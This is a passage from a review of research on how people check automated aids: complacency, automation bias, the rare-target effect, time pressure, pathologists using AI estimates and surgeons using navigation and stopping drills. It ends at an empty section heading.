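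Real people may not keep a full count. Roth, Wänke and Erev (2016), in *Click or Skip*, argue from four laboratory experiments that people underweight rare events when deciding whether to check, as they do in other decisions based on experience. One reason is that people rely on small samples. If a display is wrong in 1% of uses, the last 20 uses contain no fault about 82% of the time. A surgeon who goes by those 20 will usually conclude that checking is pointless, although in the example above it would still be worthwhile. Relying on small samples can also lead to too much checking, as when drivers check their phones because they have not had a crash. General laziness or excessive trust in machines would not easily explain this overchecking.

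### Competing tasks

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that people become complacent about checking a machine when they also have other work to do by hand, because the manual work draws their attention away. Usually nothing bad happens when they look away, which makes it easier to do so the next time.

People can stop checking without deciding to. A surgeon may intend to touch a landmark every 20 minutes, start dealing with a bleeding vessel, and then notice that 40 minutes have passed. Attention can also fail during the check itself, when the surgeon looks at the crosshairs without comparing them with the endoscope's view. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same process.

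*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes a flight-simulator comparison that provides evidence for competition between tasks. Reliable automation reduced monitoring when people had several tasks, but not when they had only one. Individual habits may also contribute. Merritt and colleagues surveyed 475 people online about their attitudes to machines and how often they would check one in imagined situations. Answers about monitoring correlated with how often people predicted they would check (0.42 in size), but answers about using automation to ease workload did not. Both measures came from a questionnaire, so this is weak evidence about what people do when busy.

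The attention and rational accounts differ most in what they predict for dangerous steps. If surgeons weigh costs and benefits, they should drop checks near the optic nerve last, because L is greatest there. But those steps also demand the most of surgeons' hands and eyes, so if checks lapse because attention is taken up elsewhere, surgeons may forget these checks first.

### The rare-target effect

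People searching pictures for a target miss it more often when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence or rare-target effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes the original experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half the pictures, 16% when they appeared in one in ten, and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred.

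Radiologists also appear to miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of cases. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The setting also differed, since the radiologists knew in the laboratory that they were in a study. Still, one would expect them to take more care with apparently real patients, and they missed more cancers in that setting.

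A leading explanation is that people have one threshold for how much evidence they need before calling something a target and another for how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and may quit sooner. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much less willing to report a target, with a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from everything else. The 1.8 figure may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

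When someone checks a machine, the rare target is the machine's error. A surgeon may keep touching the landmark as often as before, see a 2 mm gap, and attribute it to a shaky hand. In the terms of the cost-benefit rule, d falls along with p, but a log of probe touches would not show the change.

Part of this shift is what a rational observer would do. In standard signal detection theory, the evidence should favour a fault by at least the following ratio before a person reports one:

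((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a false alarm wastes ten minutes and a miss wastes 200, the required ratio rises 99-fold, from 0.05 when half of all displays are wrong to about 5 when 1% are. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* likewise describes the decision to stop searching as a trade between time saved and the risk of missing the target. Evans and colleagues think the effect is usually adaptive, since reports of very rare events are usually wrong, but that it may serve patients badly in screening. The shift is an error only if it goes further than the consequences of misses and false alarms justify, which a higher miss rate alone cannot show.

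It is uncertain how strongly the effect applies to navigation. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because repeated confirmation that nothing was there strengthened their expectation of finding nothing. Surgeons seldom get such prompt feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for them. But most of the experiments used targets in 2% to 5% of cases, and serious navigation faults may be rarer than that. Time limits did not significantly change the shift, but the tasks with strict deadlines may also have been simpler.

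### Moray's objection

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that missing a fault does not prove complacency unless we know how often the person should have looked. Someone who divides their attention perfectly between several instruments will still miss whatever happens while they are looking elsewhere. Suppose the best schedule for a surgeon is one check every 20 minutes, and somebody knocks the reference frame two minutes after a check. The surgeon could follow that schedule and still operate with a wrong display for 18 minutes.

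Merritt and colleagues note that inferring complacency from missed errors is somewhat circular, because researchers define complacency partly by those errors. The alternative is to work out how often people should look and compare that with how often they do. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried this for a flight simulation with one automated task. When they applied their model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it inefficiently but grew more efficient over time. Complacency should have made them less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson doubted that it explained the poor monitoring. Their benchmark is open to dispute because their model's best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the cost-benefit rule people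 should check a more reliable machine less often.

The objection is strongest where errors do little harm and the right rate is hard to determine. But suppose that blinding a patient counts as a loss of 100,000 minutes, roughly a surgeon's working year. With d at 0.8, a one-minute check is worthwhile if the display makes an error that would blind the patient at least once in 80,000 uses. We can therefore conclude, without a precise figure for p, that a surgeon who never checks near the optic nerve is checking too little.

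### What would separate the accounts

Removing the competing work would not distinguish the attention account from the rational one. Competing work occupies attention and also makes each minute more valuable, so both accounts predict that checks would return. A better test is to ask people beforehand how often they intend to check at each step, then log what they do. If they check less than they intended and are surprised to hear it, a lapse of attention is more likely than a choice. If they planned to skip checks on the harmless steps and keep them on the dangerous ones, and did so, that supports the rational account.

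How people's checking changes after a fault is also evidence of how they learn. After 100 clean checks, Laplace's estimate of p is about 1%. A single fault roughly doubles it, and it takes about 100 more clean checks to bring it back down. Someone who learns this way should check a little more for a long time, while someone who goes by recent events should check much more but soon relax. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports the second pattern among users of AI agents, who caught more hidden defects straight after a visible failure, but less so once a correct interaction had followed it.

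To isolate the rare-target effect, researchers would have to make checks compulsory and vary only how often the machine is wrong. If people check just as often but catch a smaller share of equally large errors when errors are rare, neither the time and effort of checking nor forgetting to check can explain the difference. The researchers would also need to count false alarms. If false alarms fall as misses rise, people have raised their threshold for reporting a fault, but if misses rise and false alarms don't fall, that would suggest people are looking less carefully.

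### Why expertise could cut either way

An expert may check faster and better than a novice. Suppose an experienced surgeon needs 15 seconds to compare the crosshairs with the anatomy, and catches 95% of errors that would each waste 200 minutes. By the cost-benefit rule, that check is worth making until n = 758. A novice who needs two minutes and catches 40% should stop at n = 38. Trattner adds that people confident in their own judgement check more, which would also favour experts if their confidence is justified.

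But the expert has probably used the system far more often. A surgeon with a thousand clean checks is already past the higher stopping point, while a novice on the tenth use is well short of the lower one. The chance of a long run without a fault depends on the fault rate. If 1% of displays are wrong, fewer than one surgeon in a hundred would get through 500 uses without a fault. If 0.1% are wrong, about six in ten would. An expert may also have had a clean run only because they missed earlier faults, so being better at spotting errors could keep the estimate of p from falling too far.

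Long experience does not guarantee a good estimate of risk either. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* suggests that experienced physicians may still act as if rare risks were less likely than they are, because they give a few recent cases more weight than all the earlier ones. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a better ability to detect errors leads some workers to delegate too much to the machine.

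The attention account also allows for both possibilities. Experts may have more attention left for the screen because their manual skills are practised, but they may also take on harder cases that use it up. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices in the rare-target effect.

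Comparing senior surgeons with trainees cannot show whether skill or uneventful use matters more, because the two usually grow together. Researchers would have to separate them, for instance by giving experienced surgeons an unfamiliar system with no track record and giving trainees a long run without faults. The experienced surgeons should catch more planted errors than trainees on both new and familiar systems if skill matters more, but their advantage should shrink or disappear on the system they know best if uneventful use matters more.

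## Laboratory experiments that count checks and limit time

Hospitals rarely log how often a surgeon compares the display with the patient, so the most exact counts of checking come from laboratories. Researchers can hide the evidence until a participant asks for it, record every request, and choose when the machine goes wrong. Other experiments have limited the time for the task. Few have both counted checks and limited time, so we know more about how deadlines affect people's agreement with a machine than about how they affect checking.

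### Opening the raw data

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system runs by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An alarm then comes on, and an automated aid names the fault. The participant can send the repair order at once or first open the raw data, such as tank levels and gas flows. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the log records which readings each person opened. Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

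Although the task is not spatial, it provides a standard for how much people should look, which is needed to meet Moray's objection. Each fault has known symptoms, so the researchers could list the readings that confirm or refute each diagnosis. Checking a diagnosis takes two readings for the simplest faults and three or four for harder ones. The hardest faults require two readings and two control actions, in which the participant adjusts the system to see how it responds.

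In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave the aid to 42 engineering students and had 14 others work without it. All had trained for half a day, and the researchers had warned those with the aid to check every diagnosis. Over two hours with the aid, the students opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, with no significant decline. They did open fewer of the useful but inessential readings, which looks more like learning to check efficiently than growing careless.

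Students checked less when checking took more work, which fits the cost-benefit rule. They carried out 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. The most automated of the aid's three versions carried out the repair itself once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Students with that version skipped more of the steps for the hardest faults, mostly the control actions.

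After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students without the aid did so. Eleven of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to recognize the error, so they would have seemed careful to anyone judging by the log alone.

The log also recorded how long each reading stayed in use. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, as if something had made them stop and think. Those who accepted the wrong diagnosis went through the check at their usual pace without registering what it showed.

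Manzey and colleagues tested that explanation on 88 more students, all using the most automated version. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as the student accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped, and the researchers asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had not opened every reading they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, when the flow had been much lower. The fifth knew of the contradiction but accepted the diagnosis anyway, and he could give no clear reason.

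Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had needed. Recall is an imperfect measure of attention, because someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may misremember a reading so that it fits. But the unchanged pace in the earlier experiment supports the same interpretation. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already published the results from the 88 students in *Misuse of automation* (2010), so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

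Jovchevski and colleagues found it largely unresolved whether people who make commission errors dismiss contrary evidence or fail to take it in. In this task, people rarely dismissed it deliberately. They usually erred because they skipped part of the check or looked without taking in the result. Making the check compulsory would help only with errors caused by skipping.

### What the first failure changes

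In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, half of the 88 students saw the aid fail on the first fault of the session, while the others saw no failure until the end. Among the students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to check it, compared with 92.0% for the others. The gap did not narrow significantly over the session.

Trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as correct diagnoses accumulated, but the log showed that checking stayed close to complete. A trust questionnaire alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the failure's effect on checking was wearing off. The lasting increase in checking differs from the result in *Looks Fine to Me*, where users of AI agents became less watchful again after one correct interaction. The warning to check everything may have helped keep the Berlin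 students alert.

The early failure also went with fewer errors at the end. Nine of the 44 students without it accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it. The numbers are less reassuring when split by how long the students had worked:

| Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
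| Failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by only one student, and there were too few errors to tell whether the protection faded or lasted. The evidence for a lasting effect is that the students kept clicking, but the same experiment found that clicking does not guarantee noticing.

In the top row, contrary to a common expectation, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses in a row made fewer errors than those who had seen five, though chance could explain the difference. Under the cost-benefit rule, checking would not have fallen much here, because Laplace's estimate of the chance of a fault is still 1 in 22, or 4.5%, after 20 clean checks. In the surgical example, a one-minute check remained worthwhile until 158 clean checks. The sessions were probably too short to test whether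 long success makes people stop checking.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory shows that people can learn only a narrow lesson from an aid's failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, analysed data from 23 students whose aid could give a wrong diagnosis or miss a fault. During training, about half of the students worked with an aid that missed two faults out of ten. The rest were only told that failures were possible. When the aid was reporting no fault in the main session, the students who had experienced the misses opened about 19 readings a minute, and the others about 14.

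Then the aid failed to report a real fault. Of the students who had only been warned that this could happen, 80% overlooked the fault, against 18% of those who had already experienced misses. When the aid missed another fault three faults later, the figures were 22% and 18%, which suggests that experiencing one miss helped the warned students more than the warning had.

At the next fault, the aid signaled a problem but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it. Across the session's first nine faults, all of which the aid had diagnosed correctly, the students who later accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened about half of the relevant readings, while those who caught it had opened 89%. Having seen the aid miss faults in training made no difference to whether students accepted the wrong diagnosis. They had learned to distrust the aid when it signaled no fault, but had not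 become more suspicious of its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe the reverse result from a 2006 experiment, in which wrong diagnoses during training made students check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely when the aid signaled no fault.

Treating the two kinds of failure separately was reasonable in this simulation, because a missed alarm is weak evidence about the quality of a diagnosis. It would be a mistake in surgical navigation, because a knocked reference frame shifts both the crosshairs and the distance alarm. A surgeon who finds an error in one has good reason to doubt the other.

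The share of students who accepted a wrong diagnosis varied widely across these experiments. It was 74% in the one by Bahner and colleagues, 43% among the 42 students with the aid, and 20% among those of the 88 who had seen no earlier failure. Manzey and colleagues report 21% for a fourth experiment that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published in 2008. All four used versions of the same simulation with students of similar background. Because the rate more than tripled between such similar experiments, none of these percentages is a good estimate for an operating room. Three of the four experiments found that some people open the evidence and still miss what it shows, so that finding is more reliable.

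### Cues that point to a place

A marker on a scene affects where people look, and a correct marker can cause them to miss something else. A log of opened readings cannot capture this problem with spatial guidance.

In *Target Cuing in Visual Search* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1999), participants searched simulated terrain for hidden military targets. A cue on a head-mounted or hand-held display pointed out some of the targets. The cue helped participants find targets they expected, but it drew their attention away from unexpected targets, even though those were more important. It drew less attention away when it was tied to the target's location in the world than when it stayed in a fixed part of the display.

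To avoid these misses, participants would have needed to search the rest of the scene. Checking the cue more carefully would not have helped, because it pointed to a real target, and comparing it with the terrain would have kept their eyes there a little longer. An accurate outline of an artery could have the same effect on a surgeon, as could a correct box around one polyp when a second lies at the edge of the picture. Planting errors in a marker's position would not reveal this problem, because it arises when the marker is right.

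Tying the cue to the scene reduces this drawback, but an overlay that fits the scene well may also be harder to doubt. When the crosshairs are on a separate screen, the surgeon at least has to look from one picture to the other, which makes comparing them a separate step.

### Agreeing more when time is short

Under time pressure, people who work with a machine may agree with it more often, check it less, or judge worse on their own, and each of these can happen without the others. Someone who always checked a display in five seconds can keep doing so under a deadline and still accept more of its errors, because the rest of the task has tired or distracted them. Someone whose own judgement has become worse may be right to agree with the machine more.

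In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues asked participants to look for targets in a simulation of drone surveillance, with an automated aid that also gave a result. They varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants depended on the aid more under time pressure, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

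A simple calculation shows why both results are expected. Suppose a person working alone is right in 80 of 100 cases, the aid is right in 95, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 23 cases. The aid will be right in 19 of those and the person in 4, so deferring to the aid is usually wise. If the aid is right in only 60 of 100 cases, they will disagree in 44, and the person will be right in 32 of those, so deferring more often will make the person less accurate.

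If a deadline lowers the person's own accuracy to 65%, the case for deferring to the good aid becomes stronger, because the aid is now right in about ten disagreements for every one in which the person is right. With the poor aid, the person still does better to trust their own judgment, but only by 26 disagreements to 21. Whether agreeing more under pressure is a bias therefore depends on whether the aid is more accurate than the person is under that pressure.

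People with plenty of time may also defer to an aid too rarely. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) summarises an experiment by Rice and Keller in which unhurried participants often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried participants complied more and did as well as the aid or better. Someone who copies an aid can only equal it, so where hurried participants did better, they must still have been catching some of its errors.

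The same paper found that time pressure helped less when the target was easy to find. This makes sense because people can judge easy targets well by themselves, even in a hurry, and so have less to gain from the aid. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* tested whether the habit of complying with the aid outlasts the deadline. It used 72 students and an aid that was right 95% of the time, and moved some students from a hurried session to an unhurried one and others the other way. A habit that carried over would be useful with an aid this accurate, but risky if the next aid were worse.

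Rieger and Manzey (2022) asked people to look for dangerous items in X-ray images of luggage and halved the time for each image. The shorter time never improved the combined performance of person and aid, even when the aid was highly reliable, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. When people saw the aid's advice before inspecting the image, time pressure worsened their performance about as much as it did without an aid. When the advice came after their own inspection, time pressure worsened performance only for people who had no aid.

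The results may conflict with Rice and Keller's because participants could do different things with the extra seconds. If a target is hard to see and more searching mainly produces doubts, a deadline stops people from talking themselves out of good advice, but if more searching would find real evidence, the deadline keeps them from finding it. Surgeons can face either situation. Ten more seconds of looking at featureless bone may add nothing, while ten seconds with a Doppler probe may show where the artery is.

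### Pathologists against a ten-second clock

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) instead tested 28 pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions*, which the opening section used to illustrate automation bias. Each expert made tumour-cell estimates for 20 images of stained tissue unaided, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate and cell markings on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown, after which the expert could no longer work on the image. The AI was a working detector, very accurate on about half of the images and well off on the rest, so the researchers did not have to invent its errors.

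Earlier findings gave them no clear prediction. They cite Rice and colleagues for increased reliance under time pressure and Rieger and Manzey for reduced reliance. Their own results separate two of the three effects of pressure:

| Measure | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
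| Reliance on the AI (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct estimates changed to wrong ones in line with the AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases (percentage points) | 19.42 | 27.79 |

The experts' own judgement became somewhat worse under the time limit, but the evidence is weak. The difference was significant only in a one-tailed test of the round without AI (p = 0.045), and a broader analysis of both rounds found no significant effect of time pressure. Error increased less with AI, but the experiment could not establish that AI had reduced the effect of time pressure.

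Reliance rose more clearly (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues measured it as the distance an expert moved between the two estimates, divided by that distance plus the distance still separating the final estimate from the AI's:

|final − first| / (|AI − final| + |final − first|)

An expert who first said 20%, saw the AI say 40%, and settled on 30% would score 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5.

The experts' weaker judgement under time pressure could justify an increase in reliance of this size. For two estimates with independent errors and no consistent bias, the best weight to give the AI is h² / (h² + a²), where h is the expert's typical error and a is the AI's. Suppose that the experts were right to give the AI a weight of 0.48 when they had time. With h at 13.55, that implies an AI error of about 14.1. If the deadline then raises h to 15.29 and leaves the AI's error unchanged, the best weight becomes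 0.54, the weight found in the experiment. The exact match is a coincidence, and nobody knows whether 0.48 was the right weight. But the calculation shows that the increase in reliance does not by itself prove that haste made the experts less critical.

The measure may also count some changes that had nothing to do with the AI. Suppose an expert estimates 30% in the first round and 35% two weeks later, after ignoring an AI estimate of 50%. The formula gives 5 / (15 + 5), a reliance of 0.25. Estimates made in ten seconds probably vary more from one occasion to the next, so time pressure could raise the score even if the experts gave the AI no more weight. Rosbach and colleagues also ran a statistical model that predicted the final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure, but noisier first estimates could produce some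 of that rise too. A group that estimated twice without AI would have shown how much estimates change on their own.

This also affects the 7% rate of automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues called an estimate correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. An expert whose first estimate was just on the right side could cross the threshold two weeks later without any influence from the AI, and the reversal would count as automation bias if the AI was also wrong.

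Time pressure could still change automation bias, despite the equal counts of 19. If one treats the estimates as independent, the data are compatible with an increase or decrease of about four percentage points, on a base of 7%. The error in those cases was 8.4 points higher under pressure, but this difference is also uncertain, because individual errors varied so much that its standard error is about six points. Both results come from 38 estimates, and a repeat with more experts could easily change either.

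*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025) used the same task, also with 28 pathology experts, to study false confirmation, in which a wrong AI estimate backs up an expert's own wrong estimate. Such agreement tended to draw the experts towards the AI's advice. Time pressure appeared to weaken this effect, even though it seems to have increased the AI's average influence. One possible reason is that noticing the agreement takes time, and an expert with ten seconds may adopt much of the AI's number without first forming a firm view of their own.

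### Whether deadlines reduce checking

Neither analysis of the pathologists counted checks, so neither shows whether an expert who moved towards the AI's figure had studied its cell markings closely or ignored them. The evidence on whether time pressure reduces checking is mixed and mostly indirect.

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009) describes a simulation in which planners matched missiles to missions. Towards the end, the researchers tightened the time requirements. Planners then used the automation significantly more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. They may have used the machine to do the same work faster, without giving up their own part in it. Because the time pressure always came late in the task, practice or tiredness may also have contributed.

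How much people check may depend as much on whether skipping a check saves time as on the deadline. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students could send a repair order as soon as they liked, and those with the most automated aid took about 21 seconds to reach the right diagnosis, against 28 for the others. In a similar task used by Lorenz and colleagues in 2002, the most automated aid waited for a fixed interval and then acted unless the participant vetoed it. Confirming early saved no time, and participants with that aid spent more time checking than those with a less automated one. Manzey and colleagues warn that practice and differences in time pressure make the 2002 result hard to interpret. It is still consistent with the cost-benefit rule, because a check that fits within a fixed wait adds almost no time.

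Fatigue, another kind of strain, unexpectedly came with more thorough checking in the Berlin simulation. Students who had been awake for more than 20 hours opened 97% of the necessary readings at night, compared with 92% in a daytime session. One of 16 accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis at night, compared with seven of 16 during the day. The tired students seem to have known that they were impaired and compensated with extra care, though they responded more slowly to one of the side tasks. People can make up for tiredness by taking more time, but a deadline limits that time, so the strategy may fail even for someone aware of the risk.

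A more direct test would combine the two kinds of experiment. Researchers could run the Berlin task with and without a deadline, log which readings people opened and for how long, and ask afterwards what they had seen. They would also need to have the same people diagnose some faults without the aid, to measure how much the deadline impaired their own judgement. They could then determine whether people agreed with the aid more often because they skipped checks, hurried them, or sensibly lost confidence in their own judgement, which the pathologists' results cannot show.

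### From students to experts

The Berlin students had strong reasons to check. They had just learned the system, the researchers had told them to verify every diagnosis, and they knew they were in an experiment. The aid also failed about once in 20 diagnoses, often enough to make checking worthwhile for almost anyone. An experienced surgeon may have used a navigation system a thousand times, with nobody nearby to remind them to check. These differences suggest that the surgeon's rate would be lower than the students' 90% or more. But a surgeon's mistake could blind a patient, which is a reason to check more than the students did.

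Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that complacency in real work develops over months and years, which a laboratory has to compress into a few hours. Short experiments are better at showing how checks fail than how often they fail. If trained and recently warned students can open a reading and fail to register it, inexperience with the system or lack of instruction is not enough to explain the lapse. Experts are not obviously immune to it, and long routine could make it more likely.

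Some evidence suggests that experts, too, follow wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots used aids that identified ice on the wings or tail of a simulated aircraft. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the aid. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended what to do. This suggests that a surgical display that marks where to cut calls for more caution than one that only shows where the instrument is.

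Expertise can also help when evidence and advice conflict. Schriver and colleagues (2008), also cited by Manzey and colleagues, found that expert pilots paid more attention to the relevant signs when a failure was present, and that more attention to those signs was associated with better decisions. The Berlin students who caught the wrong diagnosis similarly slowed down over readings that did not fit. Experience may teach experts to pause when something looks wrong more than it teaches them to check often.

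More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. The reliance score fell by about 0.06 for each step up through four bands of experience, or 0.18 between those with under five years and those with over 15. Only two participants were in the lowest band, and experienced pathologists may give steadier estimates, which would also lower the score. However, the AI was new to all of them, so the experiment comes close to one of the comparisons called for in the previous section, skilled people with an unfamiliar system. It offers modest support for the view that skill protects against a machine's errors at first. It did not test how they would treat the AI after five years in which it had usually been right.

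## Simulated operations with navigation and AI overlays

The pathologists with the ten-second clock only had to give an estimate. Surgeons who follow guidance also have to handle instruments and avoid injuring the patient, and researchers can simulate these demands with artificial skulls, cadavers and recorded operations. Most of these experiments tested whether guidance helps and did not count how often surgeons checked it, so the evidence on checking is indirect. It comes mainly from what participants knew about the anatomy and what they overlooked.

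### A drill that stops by itself

Researchers in Berlin and Leipzig ran a series of experiments with a drill that shuts off at a border marked on the scan. They simulated a mastoidectomy on an artificial skull with a replaceable piece of bone. In this operation, the surgeon drills away as much infected bone behind the ear as possible without injuring the facial nerve, the membrane around the brain (the dura) or a large vein called the sigmoid sinus, which are all close by. Sensors in most of these structures recorded any injury.

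*Auswirkungen von Navigated-Control (NC) Systemen auf die Leistung* (Luz, Manzey and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with 14 advanced medical students and new doctors. None had done the operation before, apart from two practice runs without the system. Each then operated once with the stopping drill and once without it, in a hospital operating theatre. To make the test harder, the researchers used bones in which the sigmoid sinus was more exposed than in the practice bones.

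Three of the 14 participants injured the sinus when they worked unaided, and none did with the stopping drill. Three injuries are too few to rule out chance, but laser measurements of the drilled bones also suggest that the stopping drill helped. Luz, Manzey and colleagues (2012), in *Einfluss einer Navigated Control-Unterstützung auf die Qualität des Operationsergebnisses*, compared each bone with one that an experienced surgeon had chosen as ideal. Participants removed an average of 1,793 mm³ too much bone when unaided and 464 mm³ with the stopping drill. A participant had drilled the ideal bone with the stopping drill, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit slightly.

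The operation took 100 minutes with the stopping drill and 64 without it. Participants also rated the work with the drill as more demanding (13.5 versus 9.3 on a 20-point scale), mostly because it frustrated them. They were slower to press a foot pedal when they heard a tone, which suggests they had less attention to spare. Yet their heart rates rose less, perhaps because the drill made a serious injury unlikely.

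Much of the delay came from false stops. A camera tracked the drill, which stopped at real borders but also when something blocked the camera's view. To verify whether a stop was real, participants had to look up from the microscope and read the navigation screen. The false stops were unplanned, but they are the closest thing in the experiment to a wrong machine output.

Participants also left more infected bone behind with the system than without it, 688 mm³ against 449 mm³. Luz and colleagues suspect that participants sometimes mistook a false stop for a real border and gave up on that spot too early, which would be a commission error. But the researchers did not report how often participants looked up at the screen after a stop, so we can't tell whether they skipped the check or misread the screen. They may also just have wanted to finish an operation that had already taken a long time.

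Luz and colleagues report that seven experienced ear, nose and throat surgeons later did the same operation in 34 minutes with the system and 23 without it. The operation took about 50% longer with the system, as it had for the novices. The surgeons' results were better with the system, and like the novices they showed less bodily strain but found the work more demanding. Luz and colleagues warn that the extra time can put surgeons under pressure if the hospital does not schedule for it. Based on surgeons' reports about older navigation systems, they expect the delay to last for at least the first 60 to 100 operations. A system that protects the patient from the drill can therefore take up the time its user needs to check it.

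### Knowing where things are

A surgeon needs some idea of what a display should show to notice that it is wrong. If the surgeon believes that the drill is 5 mm from the sinus and the screen shows 12 mm, the difference is a reason to touch a landmark to check the display. A surgeon who has stopped keeping track of the drill's position has nothing to compare with the screen. Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for this running knowledge of one's surroundings, and they often measure it by interrupting the task and asking questions.

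The researchers interrupted the 14 novices partway through, had them turn away from the skull, and asked how far the drill had been from each of six structures. Participants' rankings of the distances correlated moderately with the true order, at 0.51 with the stopping drill and 0.47 without it, so there was no sign that the system made them lose track of the drill's position. However, the test was too coarse to show whether they would have noticed a wrong display, because someone could rank all six structures correctly and still misjudge every distance by 3 mm.

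Participants knew less about the anatomy of the particular bone after using the system, answering an average of 1.0 out of three questions correctly, against 1.64 after working unaided. In their first report on the experiment, Luz and colleagues wrote that twelve participants located the sigmoid sinus correctly after working unaided, but only six did after using the system. For the dura, the numbers were five and one. The evidence is weak because the overall difference was significant only in a one-tailed test.

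Luz and colleagues attribute the finding to the drill stopping before participants reached the two structures. If they are right, lapses of attention had little to do with it, but the finding still matters for checking. In this operation, surgeons deliberately expose the delicate structures to know where they are. A drill that stops short of the sinus protects it but also keeps the surgeon from seeing the landmark that would show whether the border was in the right place.

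Checking also takes skill, and one worry was that people who learn with a stopping drill would never learn to find their own way. To test this, the researchers trained 21 medical students over five sessions, 11 with the system and 10 without it, and then had them all operate unaided. No one caused an injury, and the two groups had improved by similar amounts. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because even if each student had a one-in-five chance of causing an injury, a group this size would have none about one time in ten. These students could also see the bone directly and compare it with what the system did. The researchers thought that trainees might rely on the system more in keyhole surgery, where it is harder to stay oriented.

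### Warning instead of stopping

A system can also warn the surgeon about distance without stopping the drill. The same group compared both kinds of system with unaided surgery in a study of 18 surgeons. The distance warning made the operation as safe as the system that stops the drill did, and reduced physical strain as much. It also added less time and workload and reduced awareness less.

*Impact of image-guided surgery on surgeons' performance*, a literature review by Luz, Strauss and Manzey (2017), found that systems which only inform the surgeon seem to shorten operations and reduce workload, while systems that intervene can prolong operations and increase workload. *Distance control and virtual drilling improves anatomical orientation during anterior petrosectomy* tested a system that gives feedback on the drill's distance, with five expert surgeons performing ten approaches through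 the skull base on cadavers. According to the title, the feedback improved their orientation, but the sample is tiny. The shorter operations in the review are harder to reconcile with the survey of 213 German surgeons, who on average felt more time pressure with navigation. An operation can be shorter and still feel more rushed, but the survey answers may also reflect older and clumsier equipment.

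With a warning system, the surgeon can carry on carefully after an alarm, expose the sinus and find out whether the alarm was right. A false alarm therefore prompts a glance rather than stopping the work. But a surgeon can learn to ignore warnings, unlike a drill that switches itself off, and sessions with a new system are too short to show whether that would happen.

These experiments also cannot show which system is safer when the border is wrong. In the experiment with 14 novices, one of the researchers marked a single border that everyone used. If it had been 2 mm too close to the facial nerve, the stopping drill would have kept running and a distance alarm would have sounded late or not at all. The false stops interrupted people and gave them a reason to check, but a missing stop would not.

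### What surgeons overlook while following guidance

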